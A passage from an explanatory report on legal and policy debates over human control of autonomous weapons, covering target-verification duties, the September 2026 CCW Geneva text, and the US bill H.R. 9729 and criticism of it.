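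No treaty explicitly requires a human to approve each engagement. The duties fall on the people who plan or decide on an attack, and one attack can include many engagements. If a commander has confirmed that a column in open desert consists of enemy tanks, he can lawfully send a weapon that picks out the individual tanks itself. If he approves strikes on 40 houses, his staff must do everything feasible to verify that each house is a military objective, but he may approve all 40 at once. In a town, Additional Protocol I also forbids him to bombard clearly separate military objectives as though they were a single target.

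The seventh premise of the argument from speed, that the law lets a force attack without approving each engagement so that it can act faster, is therefore partly true. A force may skip this approval if someone has already made the necessary checks, but it may not skip feasible checks just to save time.

Some targets change status between approval and attack. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that briefly carries soldiers and then goes back to carrying civilians before the strike. Tanks, radars and warships rarely change status, since they are military by nature. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asks states to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to such objects and to ban those weapons that a person's presence can trigger. It proposes both as rules that would go beyond existing law.

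Lawyers and philosophers also disagree about how much a last-second approval is worth. Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, argued in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that critics overestimate soldiers' ability to reflect, which fear, exhaustion and time pressure often take away. Schwarz and Renic replied in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* that he expected too little of people and too much of machines. Heller's point is strong for a soldier under fire but much weaker for an officer at a headquarters who has half an hour to read a file. If the officer's commander cuts that to 20 seconds, the poor judgement that results is a reason to restore the time.

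### The Geneva text of September 2026

States have discussed rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, a group of experts from its member states agreed on elements for a possible future instrument. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* describes the text as non-binding and says the United States had sought flexibility on human judgment.

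According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had asked at an earlier consultation whether the law always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages a target. The agreed text affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgment, but not that direct control or oversight is always required. In the United Nations' transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Italy's delegate says that people may exercise this control and judgment directly or indirectly, and Russia's delegate says that each state should decide what form the control takes. Another United Nations transcript shows that, shortly before the text was agreed, Turkey put on record that the text should not be read as requiring constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's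 use.

The chair also explained that the text's definition of an autonomous weapon covers one that selects which targets to attack from a class people have chosen, such as enemy armoured vehicles. He distinguished this from a "specific group of targets" that the people planning the attack have picked out themselves, such as one particular formation. Under the text, an attack on such a group apparently counts as a human choice of target, even if no person approves each vehicle.

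Much of the late bargaining weakened the text. Russia, the United States and some other states insisted on changes to widely supported provisions, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The final version covers only the law of armed conflict, while drafts had covered all international law. It also drops references to ethics, the design and development of weapons, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. For a force that approves attacks in advance, losing the reference to predictability probably matters most. A commander who lets a weapon choose targets for the next hour has to know beforehand how it will behave, because he will not be judging each target himself.

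The chair removed another paragraph on 3 September. In the December 2025 draft, it was an instruction to states not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law. According to the United Nations' transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had. Austria and Brazil said they regretted the deletion.

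That December draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), had also called for states to control a weapon's effects by limiting, among other things, how long it could operate, where, and "the number of engagements" it could undertake on its own. A cap on engagements would stop a commander from turning one order into hundreds of attacks without saying so. After the September agreement, Panama complained that the report lacked some practical guidance on applying human judgment and control, but did not specify which measures it meant.

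The text went to the convention's review conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed starting negotiations on binding rules, but the convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. The conference instead gave the experts two more years to "elaborate" an instrument, as Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports. They will also recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC regretted the outcome, noting that 163 states had backed a UN resolution in October calling for negotiations. Existing law still applies, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes, so the duty to verify targets remains even without a treaty.

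### What H.R. 9729 would require

In the United States, a group of House Democrats and one Republican have tried to write human control into law. Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs announced H.R. 9729 in July 2026. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) overstates the bill by reporting that it would ensure that humans "make the final decision" when the military uses lethal force.

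The *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*, a U.S. House bill, would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any decision to use an autonomous or AI-enabled system for an intentionally lethal purpose. Because of the "or", oversight alone would be enough, so a human on the loop would probably satisfy the bill without approving any target. The bill also sets no minimum time for a decision, unlike the five seconds that ARI proposes. The sponsors describe the bill in similar terms, promising "meaningful human oversight or a human decision-maker in the loop" in the announcement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs.

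A second requirement may have more effect. For five years, anyone using such a system would have to verify each target with a second source or with data not generated by AI alone. This would rule out an attack based only on a software score. It might not have saved the school at Minab, because the bill does not require the second source to be recent. An officer might have cited the outdated target record, which was not generated by AI alone.

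Neither requirement would apply to missile defence or other systems that intercept weapons used against the United States or its forces. The exemption would not cover attacks on launchers or headquarters.

Eric Wesley, a retired lieutenant general, and Aaron Poynton, who runs a defence technology company, set out the main objection in Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed*. They fear that the Pentagon could turn the bill into a rigid rule requiring real-time approval, which might lead to the deaths of civilians and American troops, though they concede that the bill doesn't contain such a rule. They would prefer Congress to define responsibility across the whole chain of decisions, so that a commander could, for example, authorise a system to attack armoured vehicles in a defined area for one hour.

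Wesley and Poynton repeat a comparison by General Murray to show that a person's approval is not always safer. A tank gunner who correctly identified 80 per cent of vehicles on flash cards could count as ready for battle, while experimental algorithms reached about 98.8 per cent on recognition tasks. If the two tests were equally hard, that would be a good reason to let software identify tanks. But flash cards test only whether someone can identify a vehicle, and an approver in a town also has to consider who is inside it. Wesley and Poynton want the strictest human review for weapons that operate in populated areas or select people as targets, so their disagreement with the sponsors is mostly about attacks on military equipment away from civilians.

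People who want a human to approve each engagement could object that the bill is too weak, and other proposals in Congress would not satisfy them either. A draft amendment published by the House Armed Services Committee, *Limitation on the Operation of a Weapon or Weapon System* (2026), would require human approval of the decision to operate a weapon, unless the defense secretary waived the rule and explained why. One approval to switch on a drone could then cover every target it finds. The Senate's draft defense bill forbids lethal force by AI or autonomous weapons without "appropriate levels of human judgment", an open-ended phrase already in Directive 3000.09, as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls final passage of such legislation uncertain,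 and H.R. 9729 will lapse if Congress does not pass it before its term ends in early January 2027.

If the bill did pass, the Pentagon would have a year to report how far the new procedures had prevented or delayed the use of force. That report could supply some of the missing evidence on how much human approval slows the use of force. The bill does not require the Pentagon to report how many mistaken attacks the procedures had stopped, which would be needed to weigh the delays against the benefits.
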